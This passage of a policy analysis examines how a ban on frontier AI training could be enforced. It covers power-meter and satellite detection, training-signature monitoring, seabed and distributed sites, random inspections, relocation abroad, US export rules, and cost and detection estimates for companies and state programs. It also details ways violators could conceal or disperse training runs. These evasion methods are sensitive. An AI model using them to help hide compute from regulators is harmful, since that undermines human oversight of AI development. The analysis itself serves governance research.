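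A typical business closes at night and has a load factor of about 0.5, while chips that train around the clock have a load factor close to 1. Parshall estimates that 943,000 US commercial buildings use more than 25 kilowatts on average. Among buildings averaging more than 50 kilowatts in a collection of real meter readings, only 0.8% had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. If the same share applied to all 943,000, about 7,500 buildings would need a closer look. That number is rough because the buildings in the collection are not a representative sample. In a national model of building energy use, the share is near zero.

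The two analyses disagree mainly because Koopmanschap and Barten compare a small site with every customer of similar size, while Parshall narrows the list to customers whose electricity use hardly varies. Parshall's approach seems more realistic for a government searching its own country, because about 85% of US commercial meters already record use hourly or every 15 minutes, and American courts protect business premises less strictly than homes.

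Power companies have found loads of this size before. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, which is a seventh of what 16 H100s would use. In 2018, the utility in Chelan County, Washington, found home cryptocurrency mines by watching for sustained jumps in electricity use.

The largest precedent is in British Columbia, where cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates about 4,000 sites at the peak, or 24 kilowatts each. The utility, BC Hydro, used about 9,000 devices to look for differences between meter readings, as Malaysia's power company does, and eventually cut theft by more than 80%. A secret AI project could avoid this check by paying its bills, but its load factor would still look unusual.

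Sensors higher up the grid may also detect when a site switches on. On a substation meter measuring about 1 megawatt, a 26-kilowatt jump can be smaller than ordinary daytime changes, but at night it is seven to eight times the usual fluctuation. Parshall found that comparing meters at several levels of the grid makes the jump stand out during the day as well, although the measurements came from one university campus.

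These methods fail if a small site shares a meter with a much larger business, because the extra load is then a small part of the total. They also depend on a power company that reports honestly and wants to find the site. China's secret miners used far more electricity than a small training run would, and some local officials welcomed them. A foreign government would have even less reason to trust the records of a state that was running or protecting the project.

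### Power generated on site

A project that generates its own electricity avoids the power company's meter but adds equipment that aircraft and satellites can see. Gas turbines have exhaust stacks and large air filters, usually stand in rows, and need a steady supply of fuel.

By April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the company had been offered permits for 15. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines. Investigators already knew where to look because Colossus was one of the best-known data centers in the world.

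Some factories also have their own power plants, and hospitals keep diesel generators for emergencies. Koopmanschap and Barten note that policies encouraging data centers to generate their own power could make on-site generation normal, which may make it less suspicious over time.

### Telling training from other computing

Even a confirmed data center might be doing lawful work. Scher and Thiergart think satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others, let alone show what a model is learning. Inspectors with access to the site could install their own power meter.

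*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes a way to recognize training from such a meter. During training, chips alternate between calculating, which uses a lot of power, and exchanging results, which uses less. The cycle repeats about once a second, so power use rises and falls in a fairly regular rhythm. Chips that answer users' requests show no such rhythm, because the requests arrive at irregular times.

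In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. At that rate, a lawful site would still produce about three false alarms a day. Watching for a whole day worked much better. It allowed the method to catch at least 87% of runs even against the best disguise that Kimpson and colleagues tried, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run.

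These results come from a mathematical model of a data center, and real equipment may behave differently. The method detects a repeating cycle, so other machinery with a similar rhythm could trigger it. It would help inspectors work out what a known site is doing, but not find the site.

### Deliberate concealment

The satellite estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say they cannot rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They add that researchers have studied concealment very little, so the range is uncertain. A cluster at the top of that range could perform about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, roughly 70% of the estimated training compute for Grok 4.

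Combining detection methods makes a data center harder to hide. A building that looks ordinary from above may still use an unusual amount of power, and generating that power on site may make the building stand out from above. Sensors can detect vibrations from the fans and compressors of an underground site, but they have to be close by, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country.

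The seabed is the most unusual hiding place researchers have studied. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents in 75 to 100 sealed pods, drawing 150 to 200 megawatts. Microsoft's best-known underwater test, off Scotland's Orkney Islands from 2018 to 2020, drew 240 kilowatts and contained no AI chips.

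Seawater makes cooling easy, but repairs would be a serious problem. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every half hour. Many repairs involve unplugging or cleaning a part by hand, so the operator would need a lot of spare equipment or frequent visits by ship.

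Once such a site was running, outsiders would have trouble finding it:

- **Heat:** In calm water, the site could warm the surface by about 0.7°C, or 2.4°C in summer. Currents along most coasts would dilute the heat until it was smaller than natural variation.
- **Sound:** Transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz. A floating microphone would probably have to be within 5 to 20 kilometers to hear them, usually inside the country's territorial waters. Ships and wind farms hum at the same frequencies.
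- **Images:** Neither optical nor radar satellites can see equipment 30 meters down.

Construction would be much easier to notice. Only about 60 ships can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the heavy power cables that a large site would need. Satellites can watch those ships and the shipyards that can build the pods. Teague and colleagues conclude that it is harder to hide a data center on the seabed than in a mine or an ordinary industrial building, which suggests that an enforcer should worry mostly about unremarkable buildings on land.

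### Spreading a run over many small sites

A project could also divide its chips among many buildings instead of using one large site. Each building would use ordinary air conditioning, draw about as much power as its neighbors, and need no new substation or large construction project. An enforcer would then have to recognize small sites individually, the task at which satellites perform worst.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes that spreading a training run over many sites makes it considerably more expensive but still possible. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training keeps growing, frontier training could become physically undetectable within a decade.

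Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, argued in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that only about a dozen companies own enough data centers to train a frontier model, even across several locations, so a government can watch the owners instead of the buildings. Cloud companies also keep records of who rents their chips and could compare those records to catch a customer who splits a run among several providers.

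This addresses evasion by known companies well, but it is less reassuring about a group that hid its chips before anyone began counting. It also applies best to runs near the frontier, since far more organizations could afford a smaller run of 10^25 FLOP.

### Memory limits, inspections and informants

Registration rules can make small sites less useful to an evader. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a change to the institute's draft agreement, which originally counted only a cluster's computing power. The new rule also counts the fast memory attached to the cluster's chips and requires registration above 1,280 gigabytes, the amount on 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that, with this change, secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered sites would cost nearly twice as much and require five times as many sites.

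A chip register also helps because it works equally well for sites of any size. MIRI would have governments locate and consolidate existing chips when the agreement begins, which would leave fewer to spread across different sites.

Inspectors can use the number of sites against the evader, because they have to find only one to learn that a network exists. If a network has k sites hidden among N possible locations, and inspectors visit n locations at random, then

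chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − n ÷ N)^k

Parshall estimates that about 235,000 US sites use enough electricity to mask a cluster of 16 H100s. If 130 of those sites hid a cluster, inspecting fewer than 3,000 sites a year at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one cluster within two years. For comparison, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration carries out about 30,000 workplace inspections a year.

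The table gives Parshall's estimates for clusters of 16 H100s. The last column uses assumptions that are less favorable to the inspectors.

| Size of run | Inspections per year for a 95% chance | Less favorable case |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 24,000 | 40,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2,600 | 6,700 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 270 | 800 |

Random inspections are least effective against the smallest illegal training runs, because smaller runs need fewer sites. Training faster would not help the evader much, because a run that took half as long would need about twice as many sites, and inspectors would have roughly the same chance of finding a site before the run ended.

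The estimates assume that inspectors recognize the chips on every visit. If they failed to do so half the time, they would need about twice as many visits. They might also find the first site only near the end of the training run, and would then have to trace the others. MIRI expects that evidence at one site could reveal the rest of the network, but acknowledges that an operator could make the connections hard to follow.

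More sites also mean more people who might talk. Someone has to install the equipment, repair it and explain it to the building's owner. Parshall expects each cluster of 16 chips to need about one repair visit a year. MIRI argues that a project with tens of thousands of sites could never be sure that every technician would stay silent.

That argument is strong for the largest runs and much weaker for small ones. Suppose two people at each site know what it is for, and each has a 0.03% to 0.3% chance of leaking it per year, the range suggested earlier for a company hiding from its own government. Over two years, a network of 300 sites would have a 30% to 97% chance of exposure. For 15 sites, the chance would be 2% to 17%.

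*Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence work as three separate ways to check compliance, and satellite images as a less robust supplement. The first three depend on people, so they can work at sites too small to recognize from above. Inspectors with a tip don't have to search thousands of buildings, but they still need the right to enter the one they suspect. A government needs a warrant for that at home and a treaty abroad. MIRI's draft treaty would let the United States and China demand inspections of suspicious sites in each other's territory.

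## Moving training abroad or under a government's protection

Training can also move to a country that allows it, as bitcoin mining did when China shut the industry down. Since the United States restricted chip sales to China, Chinese AI companies have similarly trained on American chips in other countries' data centers. The US government acted to stop them in November 2026, so there is now some evidence on how easily training moves abroad and how far one country's law can reach beyond its borders.

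### What a company would have to move

The model is the fastest part of a training project to move. A model with 3 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 3 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can send in about 40 minutes. US export law had a category for model weights (the trained parameters) from January 2025, but the government removed it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

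Flying the chips abroad would take days, and customs clearance and export licenses could take perhaps weeks or months. A 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs 29,000 H100s, which come in about 3,600 servers. Packed for shipping, the servers weigh around 600 metric tons, or about five loads for a large cargo jet. Money can cross borders in days if a bank will handle it. A few hundred engineers would need visas and, in many cases, new homes for their families. Engineers who stayed behind and worked remotely would still be breaking the law at home.

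Building the data center is the slowest part and usually takes 18 to 30 months. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that Chinese builders routinely deliver 100-megawatt facilities in under 12 months, but a 100-day run of 10^27 FLOP would need three or four such facilities. The fastest large project was probably xAI's Colossus in Memphis. The company said its first 100,000 chips were running after 122 days, but it started with an empty factory. A company in a hurry would have to rent existing space.

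### Where a large run could go

Everlyn and colleagues estimate that the United States will have 56 gigawatts of data center capacity at the end of 2026 and China more than 24. They count about 15 gigawatts in the rest of Asia and the Pacific, 14 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and 2 in Latin America. A training run that draws 300 to 400 megawatts would use only about 1% of the combined 31 gigawatts outside the United States and China.

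These totals make hosting look easier than it is, because they include all kinds of data centers, many of which lack the power and cooling that dense racks of AI chips need. Other customers already occupy much of the space, and few single sites are big enough. The Malaysian state of Johor is one of the likelier places because its contracted capacity rose from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 gigawatts, according to Wallstreetcn's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, a Chinese report on the risks of using Southeast Asian data centers. Some of that capacity may not be built yet. The European Union's planned AI "gigafactories" are not due online until mid-2028, according to Stan's *China's AI industry is moving from models to agents* (2026).

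Limited electricity supply rules out some smaller countries but leaves many others. France exported an average of about 10 gigawatts in 2024, more than 20 times what such a run would need, while Kazakhstan had trouble supplying a little over one gigawatt for bitcoin mining.

Chips are scarcer than buildings or power. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a blog post that uses Epoch AI's data, estimates that the main American cloud companies own 16 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents. Chinese companies probably own around 2 million of the rest. That would leave about 2 million, spread over many countries and owners, and a 100-day run of 10^27 FLOP would need a seventh of those in one place.

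The plausible hosts outside the United States and China are therefore countries such as Japan, South Korea, India, France, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Many are American allies, and all depend on imported chips. A determined host could seize the chips that American companies keep on its territory, but it would then have trouble getting more.

### Chinese companies that already train abroad

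According to Wallstreetcn, many Chinese AI companies adopted a compromise the industry calls "train abroad, run at home." They trained models in overseas data centers, which could legally buy the best American chips, and used weaker chips in China to answer users' requests. Before November 2026, renting the chips remotely was mostly legal, though it could be an offense if the customer was on a US blacklist or lied about its ownership.

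Rented chips have become a large part of China's supply. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented chips make up 23% of China's computing power in 2026 and could reach 32% in 2027. About two-thirds of the rented capacity is in Southeast Asia. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post article, puts the rented capacity at 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

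Together, the first two figures imply a Chinese total of about 4.3 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 2.8 million, with a 90% confidence range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million, so the two estimates are compatible.

Some of this training may have broken US rules. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models," according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment, and China's foreign ministry defended the country's AI industry the next day. The Chinese government already shelters Chinese developers from American export law.

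This move happened under favorable conditions. Frontier training was legal in every country involved, and both landlords and Nvidia wanted the business. A company fleeing a criminal ban would find fewer willing partners. Still, roughly a quarter of one country's AI computing moved abroad, mostly in the open, within about four years of the first chip controls.

### What the November 2026 rule covers

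The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already said in guidance dated May 31, 2026 that chips for Chinese-headquartered companies needed a license wherever their subsidiaries were, but it did not require legitimate data center operators to stop serving existing customers (BIS, 2026). The new rule, which took effect on November 19, goes further. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around shipment limits.

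The rule requires a license to supply advanced AI chips to any data center worldwide if the supplier knows the site will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Existing providers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions," according to Morrison Foerster.

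The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. Those chips would need about a year to perform 10^25 FLOP.

Splitting a training run among several small sites would not avoid the rule, because the rule counts the combined capacity of data centers that share work over a network, as these sites would have to.

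A second part of the rule requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) notes that companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. The rule was written to keep chips from China, and it would do little to stop an American developer from moving its training to Johor, Malaysia.

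Violating US export regulations already carries penalties as severe as those in the Sanders-Casar bill. A criminal violation carries up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, according to Huxiu's *美国芯片新规对东南亚数据中心投资的影响* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the new US chip rule's effect on Southeast Asia. The government can also bar a company from handling any goods the regulations cover.

### The expected effect on Moonshot and its rivals

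Moonshot usually takes six months between major releases. It expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to anonymous sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, had planned to release a model with about 3 trillion parameters in November, but the new rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

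These are early forecasts from people with an interest in the outcome. Z.AI's model was also late because American companies have become better at preventing distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Z.AI did release a smaller model in November that it says performs as well as models three or four times its size.

China cannot quickly replace the rented chips with its own. Garcia Herrero reports that two leading Chinese chips perform 55–75% below an H100. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much in 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory.

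The host countries have mostly cooperated so far. Huxiu reports that Indonesia promised to enforce the rule, Singapore sought recognition as a trusted destination, and Malaysia considered a law requiring data centers to disclose their operators and chip imports. They have good reason to cooperate, since countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions and new license requirements under the rule. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reports that Nvidia told partners in Southeast Asia it was temporarily suspending shipments.

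The rule may free data center capacity for other tenants. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32% of the capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants, or as much as 63% if every unidentified tenant is Chinese. The Business Times reports that Asian data centers are already approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones. If the United States banned frontier training next year, American developers would find data center owners eager for tenants.

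### How far national law reaches

A country can punish its citizens for what they do abroad. For example, the US law against chemical weapons applies to Americans anywhere in the world. US courts presume that a federal law applies only at home unless Congress clearly says otherwise, so a training ban would have to state that it covers Americans abroad. Such a provision could change behavior quickly. In October 2022 the United States barred its citizens and permanent residents, unless licensed, from helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, and within days the Dutch company ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China.

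Extradition usually requires dual criminality, meaning that the conduct must be a serious crime in both countries. Many countries also refuse to extradite their own citizens. The United States has extradition treaties with Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Japan, but none with Indonesia, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates.

Prosecutors can sometimes satisfy dual criminality with a different charge. In 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, at the request of the United States, which accused her of misleading a bank about Huawei's business in Iran. Canada did not have the same sanctions on Iran, but a Canadian judge ruled in 2020 that the alleged conduct would still be fraud there. An AI executive who lied to a lender or chip supplier would face a similar risk. Extradition can also be slow and harm the country that makes the arrest. Meng fought hers for almost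 three years, then went home after a deal with US prosecutors, and China held two Canadians for nearly as long.

Export controls work better because they apply to the chips wherever they go. The United States claims authority over many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, including those that TSMC makes in Taiwan for Nvidia. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule still applies after someone builds the chips into a foreign product, and it covers later changes in how the owner uses them. Congress or BIS could write a similar rule against training above a compute threshold, regardless of the customer's nationality. It would be easier to enforce because American companies own about 80% of the world's AI chips.

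Sanctions add pressure by freezing a company's assets and making banks afraid to deal with it. But neither tool can switch off chips already running in an uncooperative country, so a developer willing to lose all future supplies could still finish a 100-day training run.

### Countries that do not join

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement relies on inspections to find secret violations by its members, but inspections don't address countries that refuse to join and train openly. For those countries, they would start with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, before the sanctions and possible disruption described earlier. To encourage countries to join, they would also offer security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

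This is probably enough to deter most potential hosts. A country like Malaysia would give up its supply of chips and some of its access to the American market in return for rent from one or two developers. The deterrent would be weaker against a government that sees frontier AI as a matter of survival or already has the chips it needs.

Host countries would also have to consider the risk of attack. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that data centers may increasingly become targets for adversaries who want to harm their rivals. A small country would struggle to defend a large site against a major power that decided to stop it.

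### When a government protects the project

A government that wants a training run to succeed will not enforce its own ban against it, and an employee who reports the project may go to prison. The developer also keeps access to domestic banks, landlords and power companies.

Local officials can protect clandestine training even if the national government sincerely wants to stop it. Chinese cities and provinces compete for AI companies and data centers, much as some tolerated bitcoin mines. After China began a campaign against air pollution in 2013, local governments in some industrial provinces under-reported emissions to protect their factories, until Beijing sent its own inspection teams. A national government that wanted to enforce a training ban could also send inspectors. Beijing would presumably watch an AI cluster more closely than a steel mill because the cluster would be more valuable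 to it.

A national government can hide a run inside its ordinary data center industry. Everlyn and colleagues track more than 1,000 Chinese facilities, and state-owned telecom companies own about a third of the country's capacity. A run of 10^27 FLOP in 100 days would use less than 2% of China's total capacity. Published estimates of that total differ by a factor of 15, so foreign analysts could not detect the run from a gap in the figures. The US government would have even more room to hide the same run, which would use less than 1% of American capacity.

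These two governments could carry out a secret training run without new buildings or smuggled chips. Inspectors would already know where the site was, but to find out what its chips were computing, they would need access that only a treaty can give them.

A smaller state could protect a developer from arrest but would have much more trouble than a larger one keeping the training run secret. A country with one gigawatt of data centers would have to devote a third or more of that capacity to the run, and its landlords, foreign tenants and chip suppliers would probably notice.

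### A national, allied or joint ban

The table compares three versions of a ban, using the capacity figures above.

| Who bans frontier training | Share of world data center capacity covered | Where it could continue openly | Main way around the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States | 50% | China and any willing host | Displacement |
| The United States and its allies | Between 50% and 78% | China and a few neutral countries | Displacement, mainly to China |
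| The United States and China | 72% | A few countries with imported chips | Secrecy, mainly by governments |

Opponents of a national ban argue that it would only hand the lead to rivals, and they are mostly right about China. Poleg, who charts Epoch AI's data, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the computing used to train frontier models. Even Scher and colleagues, who want a ban, expect an American pause to gain only about six months.

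Very few places can host a frontier training run, so American companies would be unlikely to scatter around the world to escape a ban. They would need imported chips and a cooperative host, and their American staff would still risk prosecution. But China is one of those few places, and its developers would not have to move.

Catching up is easier than leading. Chinese developers have relied partly on distillation from American models, and Kratsios alleges that Moonshot used it to build its latest model. If American progress stopped, Chinese developers would have no stronger model to copy once they caught up, so their progress might slow, although nobody knows by how much. They would also have fewer chips than American companies have now. A unilateral American ban could therefore delay the most capable systems by more than six months, but it is very unlikely to prevent them.

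If America's allies joined the ban, it would cover the companies that design and make nearly all advanced chips, and the countries with most of the suitable data centers outside China. Western developers would then have few places to move, so some might try to train in secret. Most frontier training would continue in China, where it would be legal. Even without the chips it rents, China would have roughly 2 to 3 million H100-equivalents, and a 100-day run of 10^27 FLOP would need only 10–15% of them. An allied ban combined with strict export controls could hold back later, larger runs, because China makes few chips of its own.

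A joint ban by the United States and China would make secret training, rather than relocation, the main problem. A developer that left either country would face sanctions from both governments, and a country that hosted it would risk its relations with its two largest potential trading partners. Scher and colleagues think the next closest developer would need a couple of years to catch up, which leaves time for that pressure to work. The chance that someone openly carries out a 10^27 FLOP training run in a third country within two years of a joint ban is perhaps 10–20%, though this is a guess that assumes both governments enforce the ban seriously.

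The governments of the United States and China would then be the most capable potential violators. Each would have the chips, buildings and staff, and would worry that the other was cheating. China would be easier to hold to the agreement while it still needed foreign chips and memory, so the United States would have more leverage in the first years than later.

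## Estimates of cost and detection for three kinds of violator

Either government could break a joint ban by keeping some of its chips out of the count before the ban began. *AI 2040: Plan A* contains the fullest published estimate of what a government could do with those hidden chips. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that also wrote the widely read *AI 2027*, released this scenario in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and inspect each other's data centers, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

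### The hidden project in *AI 2040*

The estimate depends on how many chips a government could hide and how long it would need to do something dangerous with them.

The first part resembles an audit. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed some of the plan's text, governments would find most chips in giant data centers and trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. This would locate 98.5% of existing chips, which is more optimistic than the roughly 95% that public researchers might trace today, but governments can demand sales records that researchers never see.

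The plan also gives an 80% confidence range for how much computing power China could hide without giving unambiguous evidence of cheating. If China began diverting chips a year before the agreement and the United States carried out its side competently, the range is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so China could hide 200,000 to 2.8 million of them. The median estimate was 1.5 million, before any allowance for later discovery. The project in the scenario has only about 500,000.

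The second part treats computing power as a main driver of research. About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents are used for AI research and development, which is 200 times as many as the hidden project has. The agreement takes full effect in 2030, about a year before an unrestricted race would have produced superintelligence. The hidden project reaches superintelligence in about 2044.

That date follows if the speed of research rises with the square root of computing power. A project with 1/200 of the chips would then work about 14 times more slowly, so one year of work would take 14 years. Under the same rule, which is not the paper's own formula, the work would take about 8 years with the median of 1.5 million chips. Astral Codex Ten reports that even a project with 1.5% of the world's chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. That is a harder goal,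 because a government would also have to turn its AI into military or economic power.

The 2044 date assumes that nobody finds the project after the chips disappear. The AI Futures Project expects that by 2040, lie detectors and better chip inspection will rule out a hidden project almost completely. The team thinks someone would very likely find a project of this size even without those tools, but is less sure of this. Team members had different intuitions about this part of the plan and still describe their uncertainty as substantial.

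The hidden project is large in absolute terms. It could perform about 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, more than half the estimated size of the largest runs of late 2026. Plan A can tolerate this because legal AI would be far ahead by then. Under a ban that froze legal AI at its present level, the same project might lead the world. One of its authors made a similar point about a hidden project with 100,000 chips. That project would gain little under Plan A but might matter after a complete shutdown, because it could make its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient while no one else made progress.

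### What critics dispute

The plan would require companies to publish their research, so a hidden project could read all of it. One reader asked why the project would then need more than ten years to finish a year's work. The AI Futures Project replied that it would have far fewer chips, and that the plan deliberately limits progress in algorithms because ideas, unlike chips, can leak. Publication is meant to help slow that progress by making research less profitable, since rivals could copy it. Critics answered that the first company to use an idea would still gain from it. One author has since accepted that most of the slowdown has to come from regulation.

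People also disagree about whether regulation can do that. One critic imagined officials judging a paper on a new training dataset that seems only to make a model more pleasant to use. By the time they learned that the dataset also made the model more capable, other companies would have copied it. He doubted that regulators could slow progress by more than a factor of two. He preferred destroying the factories and machines that make chips, which he thought would take 10 to 20 years to rebuild.

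Another reader worried that researchers might find a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, in which case counting chips would accomplish little. A third pointed out that a violator could disguise forbidden research as permitted work inside a monitored data center, where no chips would be missing. The plan mentions this possibility in a footnote but does not estimate how much research someone could hide.

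Other objections suggest that the plan exaggerates the danger. The critic who favored destroying factories put the chance that spies would uncover a hidden project at over 70%, and expected an attack to follow. He also believed that most AI chips break after about five years. If chips failed at a steady rate with an average life of five years, only about 30,000 of the original 500,000 would still work after 14 years. The project would have to keep acquiring chips, which would repeatedly expose it to discovery.

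The dispute over algorithms matters most because nobody can put an upper limit on how much algorithms might improve. By contrast, manufacturers know roughly how many chips they have made, which limits how many could be missing.

### Formulas for cost and detection

*AI 2040* considers only a state program. A comparison with companies needs a method that works for all three violators. The first formula compares the cost of a secret run with that of a legal one:

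cost multiplier = chip factor × dispersal factor × pay and security factor + (expected penalties ÷ legal cost)

Each factor is the number by which one problem multiplies the cost of the whole project. In the earlier example of a 10^26 FLOP run, chips made up $900 million of a $1.2 billion budget, or 75%. Doubling the price of chips therefore gives a chip factor of 1.75, not 2. The dispersal factor covers the extra computing needed when a project splits a run among several sites.

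The second formula combines three ways of getting caught:

chance of detection = 1 − [(1 − insiders) × (1 − purchases) × (1 − physical signs)]^years

Each term in the brackets is the chance that one channel fails to expose the project in a given year. Multiplying them assumes that the channels are independent, but they are not. A project that is well hidden from one channel is likely to be well hidden from the others, and a sloppy one may be exposed through several at once. This overlap makes the formula overstate the chance of detection. If the best channel caught every project that the others catch, the true chance would be that of the best channel alone.

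### The inputs

The estimates below assume a joint ban by the United States and China, with a chip register and a requirement to declare large sites. For a company hiding from its own government, detection means discovery by that government. For the other two violators, it means confirmed discovery by a foreign government or inspector.

In the tables, "measured" means someone recorded the value in a similar setting, "inferred" means it follows from related evidence, and "assumed" means it is a judgment. Each cell gives low, middle and high values.

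| Input | Company hiding from its government | Company sheltered by its government | State program | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip price ÷ legal price | 1 / 2 / 5 | 1 / 1.6 / 2 | 1 / 1 / 2 | Measured for smuggling (1.6 and 2 in the sheltered column); otherwise assumed |
| Dispersal factor, 10^24 FLOP | 1 / 1 / 1.2 | 1 / 1 / 1.2 | 1 / 1 / 1.2 | Inferred |
| Dispersal factor, 10^26 FLOP | 1 / 1.2 / 2.4 | 1 / 1 / 1.2 | 1 / 1 / 1.2 | Inferred |
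| Dispersal factor, 3 × 10^27 FLOP | 1.2 / 2 / 3 | 1 / 1 / 1.2 | 1 / 1 / 1.2 | Inferred, except 3 (assumed) |
| Pay and security factor | 1.1 / 1.3 / 1.6 | 1.05 / 1.1 / 1.3 | 1 / 1.1 / 1.3 | 1.3 for the hiding company inferred; otherwise assumed |
| Leaks per insider per year | 0.03% / 0.1% / 0.3% | 0.01% / 0.03% / 0.1% | 0.003% / 0.01% / 0.03% | Inferred for the hiding company; otherwise assumed |
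| Chance that discovery costs the project its chips | 100% | 40% | 40% | Assumed for the hiding company; otherwise inferred |

The 40% comes from the nuclear record, in which three of seven exposed projects (Iraq, Libya and Syria) ended soon after discovery.

The dispersal factors draw on simulations by Parshall. With 16 H100s at each site, a 10^26 FLOP run that finishes within two years needs 124 sites if memory is unlimited and 298 under the memory limit in MIRI's draft agreement, or 2.4 times as much hardware. With 128 chips at each site, the limit raises the number of sites from 16 to 19, a factor of 1.2. At 10^27 FLOP, it raises the number of 16-chip sites from 1,235 to 33,838, so no sensible project would use such small sites for a frontier run.

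The second table gives the yearly chance of detection through purchases and physical signs. The last column represents today's frontier.

| Channel and violator | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 3 × 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases, hiding company | 1% / 3% / 10% | 10% / 25% / 50% | 30% / 60% / 90% |
| Purchases, sheltered company | 0.5% / 1% / 3% | 2% / 5% / 20% | 5% / 20% / 50% |
| Purchases, state program | 0.1% / 0.5% / 1% | 1% / 2% / 10% | 2% / 5% / 20% |
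| Physical signs, hiding company | 1% / 3% / 50% | 5% / 20% / 60% | 50% / 80% / 95% |
| Physical signs, sheltered company | 0.5% / 1% / 3% | 2% / 5% / 20% | 5% / 20% / 50% |
| Physical signs, state program | 0.1% / 0.5% / 1% | 1% / 3% / 10% | 2% / 5% / 20% |

Most of these rates are assumptions, but chip smuggling provides some evidence for the rate at which a hiding company's purchases would be detected at 10^26 FLOP. By Epoch AI's figures, about 45% of the smuggling to China has been exposed (300,000 of 660,000 H100-equivalents), or 26% a year if spread over two years. Because the true total is uncertain, the rate could be anywhere from 10% a year to almost complete exposure.

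The 50% in the first column applies if the government searches electricity records for constant loads and the site has its own meter.

The remaining inputs are the number of insiders and how long the project has to stay hidden, including preparation. The estimates assume 20 people and one year for 10^24 FLOP, 200 people and two years for 10^26 FLOP, and 1,000 people and three years for the frontier.

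### One estimate in full

At the middle values, a company that hides a 10^26 FLOP run from its own government has 200 insiders, each with a 0.1% chance of leaking in a given year. The chance that at least one of them talks that year is 1 − 0.999^200, or 18%. Purchases add a 25% chance of detection, and physical signs add a 20% chance.

The project goes undetected for one year with probability 0.82 × 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.49, and for two years with probability 0.24, so the chance of detection within two years is 76%. If the channels overlapped completely, that chance would be 44%, the same as from purchases alone. The true figure is probably between the two.

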